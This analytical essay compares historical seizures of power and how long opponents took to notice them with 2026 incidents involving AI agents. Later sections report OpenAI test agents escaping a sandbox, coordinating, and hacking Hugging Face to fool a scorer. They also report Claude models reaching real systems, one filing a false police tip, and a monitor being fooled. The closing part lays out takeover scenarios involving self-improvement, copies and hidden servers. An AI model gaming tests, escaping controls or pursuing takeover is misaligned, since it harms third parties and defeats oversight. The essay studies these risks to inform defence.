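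*Ex-military commanders get severe prison terms for martial law roles* (The Korea Times, 2026) reports that five military commanders received prison terms of nine to eighteen years that September for sending troops and organising teams to arrest politicians. The former prime minister, Han Duck-soo, got fifteen years on appeal, but the Supreme Court overturned that judgment in November and sent the case back, according to the Chinese business outlet Yicai.

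### What the samples leave out

Powell and Thyne count only attempts to unseat the chief executive as coup attempts. Their definition excludes South Korea in 2024 because Yoon was the chief executive. They removed 52 earlier self-coups from their list for the same reason. This definition is reasonable for studying soldiers who overthrow presidents, but it undercounts illegal attempts to seize power.

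Each sample also measures attempts only from the point when a group has become visible. A coup enters the data when plotters act openly, an insurgency when enough people have died, and a protest campaign when 1,000 people have joined. The samples leave out the years a group spends small and obscure, so the time from founding to victory is longer than they suggest. They also leave out groups that opponents stopped in those early years, so the typical attempt is probably much shorter than they suggest. Because opponents' delay in recognising a threat falls largely in the missing years, none of these studies can show how long that delay usually lasts.

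All the cases also concern human organisations. Their members have to persuade one another, they quarrel, and most fear prison. Plotters succeed about half the time partly because that fear keeps them from trying when the odds are poor. There is no reason to expect the same success rate, or ten-year wars, from anything without those limits.

Rich democracies have rarely fallen, and people who doubt that a modern democracy could fall often cite this record. Przeworski and Limongi (1997), in *Modernization*, found that no democracy had ever broken down in a country with a higher income per person than Argentina had in 1975. Europe accounts for only 12 of the 457 coup attempts that Powell and Thyne recorded. These findings are real evidence for the doubters' view, but they rest on fewer independent cases than they seem to.

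By a statistical rule of thumb, if something has not happened in *n* independent trials, its true rate is probably below 3 ÷ *n*. Thirty rich democracies over fifty years give 1,500 country-years. If none of these countries had a successful coup in that time, and each country-year were independent, the risk would probably be below 0.2% a year. But the years were not independent, because these countries traded with one another, mostly shared the same powerful ally and lived through the same decades of growth. If the 1,500 country-years contain only as much information as 30 independent ones, the risk could be as high as 10% a year. The true risk is probably far lower, but this record alone is not enough to show that.

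The choice of countries also matters, because leaving out all the difficult cases makes the record look more clear-cut than it is. Argentina was one of the world's richest countries in the early twentieth century, before its long series of coups, and Chile had a stable democracy until 1973. In France in 1958, with part of the army in revolt, parliament handed power to Charles de Gaulle and let him replace the constitution, which some would call a coup and others a legal change of government.

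The evidence is most reassuring about coups in which officers send tanks against an elected government. It is less reassuring about leaders who are already in office, since many of the declines that V-Dem records began with an election victory. South Korea in 2024 was far richer than Argentina in 1975 and had been a democracy for 37 years. It still counts as a surviving democracy in a tally of breakdowns, although soldiers had been inside the Assembly building for almost half an hour when the lawmakers voted.

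## What the historical cases share and where they differ

The six cases fit on one timeline. A question mark follows each date that depends on a disputed judgement.

| Case | Founding | First signal | Point of no return | Seizure | End of consolidation | Length of rise | Opposition window |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bolsheviks | Aug 1903 | Apr 1917 | Sept–Nov 1917? | Nov 1917 | Nov 1920 | 14 years | 5–7 months |
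| Nazis | Jan 1919 | Feb 1920 | July 1932–Jan 1933? | Jan 1933 | Aug 1934 | 14 years | 12½–13 years |
| Taipings | 1843 | Dec 1847? | Apr 1852? | Mar 1853 | Never | About 10 years | 4 years 4 months |
| Aum | Feb 1984 | Nov 1989? | Mar 1995, for the subway attack only | Never | Never | Failed after 11 years | 5 years 4 months |
| Standard Oil | 1863 | Feb 1872 | About 1879 for rivals?, never for the courts | About 1880? | Never | About 17 years | 7 years for rivals, 39 for the courts |
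| Cortés | Feb 1519 | Apr 1519 | Dec 1520? | Aug 1521 | 1521 or later? | 2½ years | 19½ months |

The window for stopping the Bolsheviks counts only the Provisional Government's time in power. The Tsar's police had watched the party since 1903, and counting that period would lengthen the window to about fourteen years. The length of a rise is still a poor guide to how long a particular opponent had. Lenin and Hitler both reached office about fourteen years after their parties began, but Hitler's opponents had more than twenty times as long to stop him as Kerensky had to stop Lenin.

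### Five patterns, and the cases that break them

Three of the movements stayed small for years and then grew quickly during a crisis. Most of the Bolsheviks' growth came in the last eight of their 171 months, after the Tsar fell. The Nazis' vote rose sharply in the last third of their fourteen years, mostly during the Depression. The Taipings fought their way from a village to Nanjing in just over two years, after bandit armies had tied down the government's soldiers. Slow early growth was therefore weak evidence that growth would stay slow. But Standard Oil's share of refining grew quickly throughout the 1870s, Aum gained members fastest in its first five years, and Cortés was never obscure to the people he invaded.

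The people who noticed the danger first often lacked the power to act, as with Wang Zuoxin in Guangxi, the families and lawyers who complained about Aum, and the oil producers of Pennsylvania. They all had quarrels with the people they accused, which made them look less reliable. In Russia and Germany, however, the Tsar's police and the Prussian government recognised the threat early and used their powers against it.

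Part of the difference is that the Nazis worked in the open. Karl Loewenstein, an émigré German legal scholar, pointed out in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, I* (1937) that fascists needed publicity, whereas earlier revolutionaries had worked in secret. States had laws against secret societies but hardly any against open propaganda. Authorities could detect an open movement more easily than Aum, but had more trouble finding a law it had broken.

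Opponents missed several chances in every case, but this pattern would appear anyway because the cases were chosen for their success. For example, Aum would not be in the table if the police had broken it up in 1990.

Stopping a rise usually took less effort and risk at the start. The Qing would have needed only a few dozen arrests early on, but later had to fight a long civil war. Standard Oil is the clear exception, since its opponents risked little more than legal fees in both 1879 and 1911. In Germany the difficulty increased suddenly. The police enforced the ban on the SA in April 1932 without serious resistance, but a year later Hitler's government controlled the police.

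Finally, opponents could still stop a riser for as long as it lacked armed force. Standard Oil had no soldiers, and Aum had nerve gas but nothing that could hold off the police. Loewenstein (1937), in *Militant Democracy and Fundamental Rights, II*, went further, arguing that a determined government with a loyal army can always put down a rising. He listed ten risings and mutinies that failed between 1920 and 1935. "Always" is too strong, because the Qing army at Yong'an was loyal and still let the Taipings escape. Having their own army did not make risers safe either, since the Bolsheviks and the Taipings both had to fight for years after they took a capital. Hitler left his opponents less chance to stop him than those two groups did, because he took over the state's police and won the army's obedience.

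### Mussolini's quicker rise

Benito Mussolini, whose example Hitler tried to follow in 1923, is not in the table, but his rise can be compared with the cases that are. He founded his Fascist movement in Milan in March 1919, two months after the Nazis began in Munich. In October 1922 armed Fascists gathered to march on Rome, and the prime minister asked King Victor Emmanuel III to declare martial law. The king refused and offered Mussolini the government. The army could probably have dispersed the marchers, and the political scientist Giovanni Capoccia, in *Defence of democracy against the extreme right in inter-war Europe*, counts the king's decision among those crucial to the outcome.

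Mussolini had needed three years and seven months, about a quarter of Hitler's time, but he then took longer than Hitler to secure his power. At first he led a coalition in a working parliament. In June 1924 Fascists murdered Giacomo Matteotti, a Socialist deputy who had denounced violence and fraud in that year's election. Most opposition deputies walked out of parliament in protest, hoping the king would dismiss Mussolini, but the king did not. On 3 January 1925 Mussolini took responsibility for what had happened, dared parliament to prosecute him, and began to build an open dictatorship.

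That was 26 months after Mussolini took office, compared with 18 months for Hitler. If consolidation ended only when Mussolini banned the other parties in November 1926, it took four years, longer than the rise itself. Even then the king could still dismiss him, and did in July 1943, when Italy was losing the war.

The two fascist parties began within weeks of each other, but their timing differed so much that neither case would have been a good guide to the other. Opponents in Italy had little time before the seizure of power in 1922, though the Matteotti murder later gave them a second chance. Opponents in Germany had much longer before the seizure in 1933 but got no such chance afterward.

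### Early measures and late proof

Opponents often waited even though acting early is easier. Capoccia (2026), in *Countering Illiberalism in Liberal Democracies*, attributes this to a "temporal paradox". When an anti-democratic party is new, its opponents have many measures to choose from but little proof that they need them. As the party grows, they gain proof but have fewer measures left. For example, it is easier to ban a party with 3% of the vote than one with 25%.

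He draws this as two lines on a graph, with public evidence rising over time and the number of workable measures falling. Opponents act once the evidence reaches a threshold, and can use only the measures that still work at that date. Outside information, such as a leak or the experience of a neighbouring country, can bring the date forward. Missing laws or weak organisations push it back, because opponents must first build what they need and justify it to the public. In terms of the usable window, outside information shortens the detection lag and ready-made laws shorten the response time.

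Only evidence that opponents can use in public counts towards the threshold. A party leader who privately sees the danger risks splitting his party if he proposes an alliance with old enemies before his members see it too. This helps explain why the unpublicised Prussian treatise of August 1930 had so little effect.

Capoccia does not test his theory on data, and it does not fit the case of Standard Oil. In that case, the available measures grew along with the evidence, because Congress passed new laws and the Supreme Court learned to apply them. The theory works best where a rising power's growth takes away its opponents' means of stopping it, as when a party wins seats that its opponents would need to pass a ban or puts its own men in charge of the police.

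### Finland, 1929–1932

Some opponents used the time they had. The Lapua Movement began in November 1929, when people in the Finnish town of Lapua attacked a parade of young communists. It spread across the country with support from much of the conservative establishment. Its men wrecked a communist newspaper's presses, beat opponents and drove some of them to the Soviet border. In the summer of 1930 the government hesitated to use the police or the army against the movement because it suspected them of sympathising. Under pressure from the movement, parliament passed laws against extremism, which the authorities used to drive the communists out of public life.

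In October 1930 Lapua men kidnapped a former president, and after 1931 most moderate and conservative parties distanced themselves from the movement. Capoccia thinks the Agrarians, the main party of the centre, mattered most. They had tolerated Lapua's violence while it was directed at the communists, and they had less reason to tolerate it once the communists were gone.

On 27 February 1932 about 400 armed men broke up a Social Democratic meeting at Mäntsälä. The Lapua movement's leaders joined them and demanded that the cabinet resign. Two days later the cabinet ordered the leaders' arrest under a law their movement had demanded against the communists. The army's commander, Aarne Sihvo, resisted strong pressure from inside the army to side with the rebels. On 2 March President Pehr Evind Svinhufvud told the rebels by radio that those who went home would escape punishment unless they had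 instigated the revolt. The rising ended within eight days, without a battle, and the authorities banned the movement later that year.

Finland's leaders acted quickly only at the end. For most of 1930 they gave in to the Lapua movement or bargained with it, and Svinhufvud became prime minister that July with its approval. His standing on the right probably helped in 1932, when he needed nationalists to obey him. Parliament outlawed private party armies in 1933 and political uniforms in 1934, so neither law can explain why the 1932 rising failed.

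### Belgium, 1936–1937

Belgium acted sooner, against a smaller party. Léon Degrelle, who ran a Catholic publishing house, turned his movement, Rex, into a separate party in February 1936 and accused Catholic politicians of corruption. In May it won 11% of the seats in parliament, nearly all of them taken from the Catholic Party. Flemish nationalists and Communists won another 12%. Part of the Catholic Party wanted to ally with Rex. Capoccia considers this more dangerous than Degrelle's popularity.

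For a month nobody could form a government. King Leopold III then summoned the leaders of the factions inside the Catholic, Liberal and Socialist parties and asked them to govern together. Two days later they had a cabinet under Paul Van Zeeland. The new government banned a Rexist mass demonstration in Brussels, kept Degrelle off state radio and arrested some of his followers. The Catholic leadership cut its ties with Rex and gave its Flemish wing more say to keep it from drifting away.

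In March 1937 Degrelle had a Rexist deputy and all his substitutes resign so that he could stand in the by-election himself. Parliament responded by passing a law against future manoeuvres of this kind. The three governing parties backed a single candidate, Van Zeeland, who beat Degrelle by about four to one in April, eleven months after Rex's electoral breakthrough. Degrelle might have lasted longer if he had not risked a contest that united his opponents.

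### What made the defence possible

Capoccia finds that Finland and Belgium both differed in two ways from Italy and Germany, where democracy fell. First, their border parties, his term for the moderate parties closest to the extremists, stayed with the other democrats after some wavering. Such parties lose votes to the extremists and are tempted to ally with them. In Italy and Germany, important parts of these parties did so, wrongly believing that they would lead the new alliance. Second, Svinhufvud in Finland and Leopold in Belgium used their influence as heads of state against the extremists, while Hindenburg in Germany and Victor Emmanuel in Italy gave way at similar moments.

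Czechoslovakia had better laws than either survivor and could have used them to ban the Sudeten German Home Front before the 1935 election. The cabinet was divided and left the decision to President Tomáš Masaryk, who let the party run because he feared for the coalition and hoped that sitting in parliament would make the party more moderate. The party won about two thirds of the Sudeten German vote. The government then contained it with emergency laws and concessions to the German minority, until the European powers broke up the country at Munich in 1938.

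These comparisons cover few countries, and the threats were not equal. Rex never came near the 37% of the vote that the Nazis won in July 1932, and Loewenstein saw little acute poverty in Belgium in 1937. Border parties may find it easier to stay loyal when the extremists are weaker, so their loyalty may be partly a result of that weakness rather than its cause.

### The case for militant democracy

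Loewenstein based a general policy, "militant democracy", on the experience of the 1930s. He thought fascism was a technique for gaining power, with hardly any ideas behind it, so democracies could defeat it by blocking each part. They could ban subversive parties, private armies and political uniforms, and suspend some basic rights for a time. He thought success depended partly on how early a country passed such laws, and that the right time had been soon after Hitler took power.

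According to Loewenstein, fascism had not got out of control in any democracy that adopted anti-fascist laws. Germany had adopted such a law in 1922, but he blamed the law's failure on hostile courts and half-hearted enforcement. His claim is hard to refute if every law that fails can count as badly enforced.

Estonia is a worse problem for Loewenstein. In March 1934 its president, Konstantin Päts, used emergency powers to ban a far-right movement that was close to taking power. Loewenstein praised this as preserving democracy by undemocratic methods and expected the emergency to pass, although Päts was already ruling through a single party. Capoccia counts Estonia among the democracies that broke down. He lists 22 European countries that were democracies around 1920. Democracy survived in ten of them. In another ten, rulers or others within the establishment ended it, in several cases to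 keep extremists out. An extremist party took over from outside the establishment only in Italy and Germany.

Opponents who act early can do the damage they are trying to prevent. Croce (2024) argues that Loewenstein's model of militant democracy is itself a form of conservatism that can harm democracy. Capoccia (2019), in *Militant Democracy and the Study of Political Tolerance*, describes militant democracy neutrally, as policies that limit the rights of "real or perceived" anti-democratic groups. Even this definition allows for error, and early on, officials find it hardest to tell groups that are anti-democratic from those that only seem to be.

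### What set the pace

Six factors largely determined how fast these rises went, and any comparison with an AI has to account for them. They usually slowed both those gaining power and their opponents.

| What set the pace | How it held back risers | How it held back opponents |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and trusting people | A police agent sat on the Bolshevik Central Committee | Kerensky could not rely on his own garrison |
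| Elections and other calendars | The Nazis could turn support into seats only when Germany voted | Russia scheduled its assembly election for 18 days after what became the date of the Bolshevik seizure |
| Money | Standard Oil had to pay for the rivals it absorbed | The Qing treasury ran out of funds for its armies |
| Weapons | Aum took its weapons plants apart in 1990 and lost more than a year | Heavy guns reached Yong'an four months after the town fell |
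| Travel and communication | Hitler could address only 21 meetings in six days, even by aeroplane | The governor of Cuba's army landed a year after Cortés |
| Fear and division | The Taiping leaders began killing one another in 1856 | Brüning refused to treat the Nazis as being as dangerous as the Communists |

Winning people over seems to have been the slowest part. The Taipings grew much faster once they could recruit by force as well as by preaching, and Aum's wealth grew much faster than its membership.

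Fear and division were the main reasons opponents wasted the time they had. In several cases they tolerated or even helped a rising group because they feared someone else more. Kerensky armed Bolshevik supporters against Kornilov, Finnish conservatives tolerated the Lapua movement while it attacked communists, and the Tlaxcalans joined Cortés against the Mexica. Loewenstein thought that disunity among its opponents had helped fascism more than anything else in every country where it took power.

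The same things slowed both sides, so a rising power would gain most by escaping limits that still slowed its opponents. The Taipings broke out of Yong'an 52 months after Wang's complaint, and the Qing needed 36 of those months to recognise the threat. If both sides had moved twice as fast, the Qing army would still have had about five weeks for a siege with heavy guns. If only the Taipings had moved twice as fast, they would have broken out ten months before the government recognised the threat.

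## How quickly AI agents were noticed and stopped in 2026

In July 2026 a group of AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. An agent is an AI model that works through a task on its own, using software tools. Nobody had told these agents to attack a real company. Both companies later published detailed chronologies, so it is easier to date how long the agents took to be noticed and stopped than in any of the historical cases.

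### What OpenAI saw before the break-in

The agents were taking ExploitGym, a test of whether a model can turn software flaws into working attacks. They worked in a sandbox, a sealed environment meant to keep them off the open internet. OpenAI had switched off some of its usual safeguards to measure the agents' full ability.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| 12 May | An agent in a training run leaves the first message for other agents |
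| 26 May | Agents reach the internet without permission, and an OpenAI team sees it at about this time |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raises an alert, and on-call staff let the test continue |
| 5 July | OpenAI takes a compromised internal system offline |
| 7 July | Cybersecurity tests resume |
| 8 July | Agents reach the internet again |
| 11–13 July | Agents break into Hugging Face |
| 16 July | Hugging Face discloses the intrusion without knowing who was behind it |
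| 19 July | Another alert leads OpenAI to start stopping the tests |
| 20 July | OpenAI connects its agents to the intrusion, tells Hugging Face and begins containment |
| 21 July | OpenAI discloses its part publicly |

Most of these dates come from the technical report that OpenAI published in August. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, studied the agents' behaviour. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Greenblatt, 2026) explains that their work did not cover OpenAI's safeguards or the company's own investigation. The account of who decided what therefore comes from OpenAI itself. It is unflattering enough to be credible, and OpenAI concedes that some early signals could have led to a quicker response.

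The decision that looks worst in hindsight was made on 27 June. Responders had traced the suspicious activity to an ExploitGym run and seen that the agents were using an internal service as a message board, but the on-call staff advised that there was no need to stop the run. They may have reasoned that a test of hacking skills is bound to produce activity that looks like hacking. Investigators in Oregon had made a similar mistake about the poisoned salad bars.

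Eight days later, the agents' activity had brought down the same service, and responders found that agents had gained administrator-level control of it. They took it offline the same day, revoked the agents' login details and rebuilt it with the known weaknesses blocked. But the leaders of incident response did not yet know about the message board or see why the agents' cooperation mattered. The tests restarted on 7 July, and by 00:06 UTC on 8 July agents had found another way out.

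### Nine days too late

The point of no return for preventing the break-in was 04:38 on 11 July, when Hugging Face's systems first gave up internal data. OpenAI recognised that something was seriously wrong on 19 July and needed about another day to contain it. That leaves a negative usable window:

| First signal | Opposition window | Detection lag | Response time | Usable window |
|---|---|---|---|---|
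| Internet access seen in late May | 46 days | 54 days | 1 day | −9 days |
| Alert of 27 June | 14 days | 22 days | 1 day | −9 days |

There is a case for the later starting date, because the agents in May were working on unrelated tasks. The choice doesn't affect the result, since an earlier first signal lengthens the window and the detection lag by the same amount. The result depends on the date of recognition. If 5 July counts as recognition, the lag was 40 days, and OpenAI still had six days to prevent the break-in. It used two of them on repairs, then resumed testing, and later had to recognise the same threat again, as the German authorities did with the Nazi Party.

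Each company also had only part of the evidence. Hugging Face knew that someone had broken in, but not who. OpenAI had the agents and their logs, but did not learn of the break-in until a week after it happened (Forlini, 2026, *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face*). On 17 July it wrote to Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intruder had touched its data. The companies connected their investigations on 20 July, when OpenAI reported stolen login details it had found and Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them.

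Once OpenAI took the alert of 19 July seriously, it responded quickly compared with the historical cases. The alert came at 12:03, and responders began stopping the tests at 17:37. But in those five and a half hours, agents read 956 stored secrets, such as passwords and keys, and created a new administrator account, which responders deleted eight hours later. These agents ran on a different model from the one behind most of the July break-in. They had regained administrator access with the help of material that the earlier agents left behind, so part of the threat remained after the first attack ended.

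### A weekend at Hugging Face

Twenty-six minutes after the first leak, an agent posted stolen login details where the other agents could use them. Agents first ran their own commands on Hugging Face's servers that afternoon. Less than 13 hours later they had administrator-level access to several groups of machines.

Schneier on Security's *More on the OpenAI Agent's Attack on Hugging Face* (2026) reproduces Hugging Face's summary of the attack, which covers about 17,600 actions between 9 and 13 July. The agents spent most of the first two days getting out of OpenAI's environment and looking for a way into Hugging Face's. On 11 July they took 7,677 actions, an average of more than five a minute, according to noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*.

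Hugging Face's defenders did much better than OpenAI's, but the weekend made their job harder. The intrusion lasted two days and ten hours, from Saturday until the last recorded action at 14:14 on Monday, after the security team had cut off network access. Several security systems produced warnings during that time, but nobody ranked them as urgent or connected them until late. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious one reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

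AI helped the defenders as well as the attackers. Hugging Face credits a system that uses a language model to separate real warnings from routine noise with detecting the attack (*Security incident disclosure*, 2026). The company then had AI agents go through the log of more than 17,000 events, and it says they reconstructed the attack in hours instead of the usual days.

Hugging Face first tried to investigate the attack with leading commercial models, but their safety rules blocked the work because they could not distinguish someone studying an attack from someone planning one. The company then switched to GLM-5.2, a model that anyone can download and run. An attacker whose safeguards are off can therefore gain time on a defender whose model blocks the investigation, although the defender can avoid this delay by choosing and testing a model in advance.

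### Anthropic's discoveries

OpenAI's disclosure prompted its rival Anthropic to check its own tests. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that reviewers started on 23 July and stopped all cybersecurity tests the same day. By the next day they had searched 141,006 test runs and found three incidents in which Anthropic's Claude models had gained access to the systems of real organisations. The earliest dated from April. Anthropic notified two of the organisations on 27 July, was still trying to reach the third, and published its findings on 30 July.

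Anthropic had the evidence in its records for up to 16 weeks before anyone looked for it, and then found it in about a day. Neither of the two organisations that Anthropic had reached by then had noticed anything. A follow-up assessment from Anthropic in September added a fourth incident, from January. The July search had missed it, and reviewers found it in August. They then searched 481 million transcripts and found nothing else as serious.

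In all four incidents, the company had told Claude that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a mistake in the set-up had left the connection open. The runs lasted between about 10 and 34 hours, so even a weekly review would usually have come too late to interrupt them. The quickest recorded defence was a public software site's automatic security system, which removed a harmful program about an hour after Claude put it there, but fifteen real systems had already run it.

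Understanding the incidents took longer than finding them. In July Anthropic mainly blamed the faulty set-up and thought the models had honestly mistaken real systems for simulated ones. Six weeks later it concluded instead that the models had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless in pursuing their tasks. One of the three models first reported had stopped by itself when it realised its target was real, but when Anthropic reran parts of that test, the model usually carried on.

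A less serious case took almost as long to come to light. On 18 July a small model, Claude Haiku 4.5, was supposed to invent and carry out example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. It submitted a false tip about an unsolved murder to the Philadelphia police, as Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026) reports. Anthropic told the police on 7 October, according to CBS News' *Philadelphia police says its unsolved murder website received "false homicide tip"* (2026). The police complained of a two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip, but the delay was 81 days, closer to three months.

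Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026), published two days after the company notified the police, described several kinds of unintended behaviour on real websites, including some run by US government agencies. Anthropic judged the impact minimal, which is probably right about the direct harm. But the delay was as long as in some of the serious cases, so the small impact is little evidence of how quickly the company would have noticed serious harm.

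| Incident | Who noticed | Time until they noticed |
|---|---|---|
| Break-in at Hugging Face | Hugging Face | At most 2 days 10 hours |
| The same agents' earlier activity | OpenAI | 54 days from the first signal |
| Claude incidents from April onwards | Anthropic | Up to 12–16 weeks |
| Claude incident in January | Anthropic | 6–8 months |
| False tip to the police | Anthropic | At most 81 days |

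These figures exclude undiscovered incidents, so the true average lag may be longer. But most of the long lags occurred when nobody was systematically looking. Both companies have since added monitoring, so the 2026 figures may not apply to 2027.

### What the agents wanted

None of these agents was trying to gain lasting power. They were cheating on a test that OpenAI had set them. Hugging Face inferred from its logs that they were trying to steal the answers. METR and Redwood Research, which could read the agents' written reasoning, concluded instead that the agents had already found a way to produce an answer to any task without solving it. The agents reasoned that the automatic scorer might detect this, and most broke into Hugging Face to learn how the scorer worked so that they could fool it.

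The Claude models also pursued only the exercises Anthropic had given them. Anthropic found no sign that they had other goals, worked with other agents or tried to avoid oversight. The OpenAI agents ran on OpenAI's computers, and OpenAI could turn them off. So 11 July was a point of no return for one company's data, but none of the incidents came near a point of no return for control of anything larger.

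The agents also did not hide from people the way Aum hid its weapons programme. Some tampered with records to deceive the scorer, but Greenblatt reports that they only rarely seemed motivated to deceive humans, and many described the cheating openly in their reasoning. OpenAI therefore took a long time to notice even though the agents concealed little. An AI trying to keep its plans secret would presumably be harder to catch, even for a company that had learned from what happened in July.

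The incident does show how quickly agents can organise. One agent set up a new message board on 8 July, and within a few hours more than 50 had posted on it. The same fiftyfold growth took more than five years in the slow case worked out at the start. Over the next five days about 1,200 agents used the board, and some 700 joined the attack on Hugging Face. But OpenAI had started all of these agents for its own tests, and they had no means of paying for more, so they were not recruits in the sense that new Bolsheviks were.

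### Reporting deadlines

Governments have begun to require AI companies to report serious incidents, and the deadlines vary a great deal.

| Rules | Deadline for a first report |
|---|---|
| EU code of practice | 2 days for serious disruption of critical infrastructure, 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach, 10 for a death, 15 for other serious harm |
| California | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury |
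| New York, from 1 January 2027 | 72 hours |

The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to report serious incidents without undue delay. The *General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025), which companies can voluntarily follow to show that they comply with the Act, sets the deadlines in days. California's reporting rules are in its Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, and New York's are in its RAISE Act.

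All these deadlines start when the company learns of the incident, so they limit how long it can take to respond, but not how long it can take to detect the incident. OpenAI publicly disclosed its agents' link to the break-in a day after finding it, sooner than most of the rules would have required, but eight days after the attack had ended.

Starting the reporting deadlines earlier could have helped. If OpenAI had been required to report what its responders found on 5 July, its report would have been due in New York on 8 July and under the EU's rules for cybersecurity breaches on 10 July, the day before the break-in. California's deadline would have fallen on 20 July, a week after the break-in ended. Even the earliest report would have given officials only three days to read and understand it and persuade OpenAI to keep the tests switched off.

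It is doubtful that the discovery of 5 July would have been reportable under California's law. The law covers a loss of control only if it causes death or injury. It also covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe. Lawyers could dispute whether agents fooling an automatic scorer met that test. Narrow definitions spare officials many minor reports but also exclude many early signals.

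Members of the US Congress are considering stronger federal rules. The SAFE AI Act, a discussion draft, would place government evaluators inside AI companies, where they might notice a problem before the company reported it. But most of its measures would take 18 months to start, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Transformer, December 2026). That is almost ten times as long as the episode at OpenAI, from the first disallowed internet access to public disclosure. Officials need time to hire evaluators and write rules, and the delay would happen only once. Still, Standard Oil's opponents lost their first decade because they had no suitable law, and if an AI incident happened during those 18 months, the government would have roughly the powers it has now.

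### Plans for an emergency

The RAND report by Somani and colleagues criticizes the lack of thresholds, and the events at OpenAI support that criticism. On 27 June the on-call staff had an alert and had correctly identified its source, but they had to judge for themselves whether it was serious enough to stop a test. OpenAI is now writing thresholds for that decision, along with rules about who may order a pause.

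The Institute for Security and Technology proposes warning levels and exercises for the same purpose. July's events did not reach the top of its five-level scale. Such a scale would have given the on-call staff something to compare the alert with. Exercises could help with a different problem, which was that OpenAI and Hugging Face had to work out during the emergency that they were investigating the same attack.

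The incident clearly falls on the recoverable side of Gruetzemacher's division between costly and impossible recovery. Recovery still took longer than the attack. OpenAI had to rebuild a compromised group of servers, and by 23 July it reported that it had shut down all work involving the model family behind most of the break-in. On 29 July, nine days after containment began, it found and shut down one more version. OpenAI had that much time because the agents were no longer trying to advance.

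| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Agents share the first stolen login details | 26 minutes |
| OpenAI's new target for notifying staff of a warning | 30 minutes |
| OpenAI's new limit for showing that a severe warning is false | 30 minutes |
| Agents go from first commands to control of several groups of machines | Under 13 hours |
| Agents' whole intrusion at Hugging Face | 2 days 10 hours |
| Legal deadlines for a first report | 1–15 days |
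| Start of most measures in the SAFE AI Act | 18 months |

Only the company's own response targets are on the same timescale as the agents' actions. OpenAI now expects staff to pause an activity if they cannot establish within half an hour that a severe warning is a false alarm. Under the previous default, the test on 27 June continued because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Japan's police had also waited for more proof before raiding Aum. Wrongly pausing a test wastes some computing time, so a company can tolerate many more false alarms than a police force can tolerate mistaken raids.

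OpenAI says that its current monitoring would have alerted its security team more than a day before the break-in. That would have been ample time for a team that paused within the hour. But OpenAI made this judgement already knowing how the attack unfolded, and someone would still have had to act on the alert.

Anthropic has gone further by automating the first response. Its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* describes a system that monitors for attempts to escape a test or use an unexpected internet connection. The system blocks the action before it takes effect, ends the task and then alerts a human. This reduces the response time almost to nothing for the behaviour it detects.

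It is less certain how much misbehaviour monitors recognise. When Anthropic tried its new monitors on the three incidents it had found in July, those that block actions as they happen reliably caught the behaviour. A second kind, which reads a model's written reasoning afterwards, missed the case that worried Anthropic most because it treated as true the model's repeated claim that it was in a simulation.

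## Whether an AI's rise would keep a historical pace

Lenin and Hitler gained strength only as fast as people joined, funded and obeyed them. An AI would avoid some of those limits, and much of the argument about how quickly it could take power is about which ones it would avoid.

### How fast an AI could become more capable

The blogger Scott Alexander sets out the case for a sudden change in *Superintelligence FAQ* (2016), which he loosely adapted from a 2014 book by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In a slow takeoff, AI takes decades or centuries to go from below human ability to far above it. A moderate takeoff takes a few years, and a fast one takes days or weeks.

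Alexander's evidence for a moderate takeoff includes the board game Go. As late as September 2015, no program had beaten a professional in an even game. The following March, one beat an 18-time world champion four games to one. Better hardware could also produce a jump. If someone moved a program as able as Einstein to a computer 200 times faster, it would do five years of thinking in about nine days.

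The argument for a fast takeoff relies mainly on an AI that improves itself. In an example close to Alexander's, the first improvement takes 9 days and each later one takes 10% less time than the one before: 8.1 days, 7.3 days and so on. Any number of improvements takes no more than 9 ÷ 0.1 = 90 days in total, so an AI that starts on 1 January is improving itself every second by the end of March.

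Self-improvement would keep speeding up an AI's progress only if the gains never shrank. If the first improvement made the AI 10% faster, the second 5%, the third 2.5% and so on, it would end up only about 21% faster than it began. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), by the philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse, says that for progress to be rapid and lasting, doubling the research effort must at least double the result, and this must hold through many doublings. The first successful plain-paper photocopier saved time for the people designing the next one, but it did not lead to rapid, lasting progress in photocopiers. Past software research has usually met the condition, and MacAskill and Moorhouse put the odds that automated AI research would keep accelerating itself at roughly even.

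Even after a fast takeoff, an AI would start with only the computers, money and permissions it already had. It would still have to gain control of a country or an economy, which could take much longer than the takeoff.

### Copies instead of recruits

Holden Karnofsky, a writer and grant-maker, thinks an AI could defeat humanity without being much cleverer than people. In *AI Could Defeat All Of Us Combined*, on his blog Cold Takes, he assumes that developing an AI takes far more computing power than running it. Using figures from a report by the researcher Ajeya Cotra, he estimates that whoever built the first human-level AI could use that computing power to run several hundred million copies for about a year each. That is more than 1,000 times Google's workforce, and 5–10% of the world's working-age population.

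Winning people over was the slowest part of most human rises to power. An AI doesn't need to persuade copies of itself, and those copies could communicate far faster than people. Sensemaker's *After AGI* describes a Google DeepMind report on digital minds that can share experience directly and that people can copy, speed up and pause.

Karnofsky assumes that the copies would work together against people, and he leaves the reasons to other essays. The agents that broke into Hugging Face did cooperate, but only to cheat on a test. Identical copies would also share weaknesses, so a monitor that detects plotting in one copy would have a good chance of detecting it in the others.

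People could also switch off the servers. Karnofsky grants that this would make things harder for the AIs, but expects them to find computers that nobody would shut down. They might use persuasion, money or threats to get people to rent servers for them, or falsify a company's records so that its machines seemed to be doing ordinary work. Relying on people brings back the recruitment problem, because any helper could go to the police. But the AIs might need only a few helpers, since about a dozen people were enough to carry out Aum's crimes.

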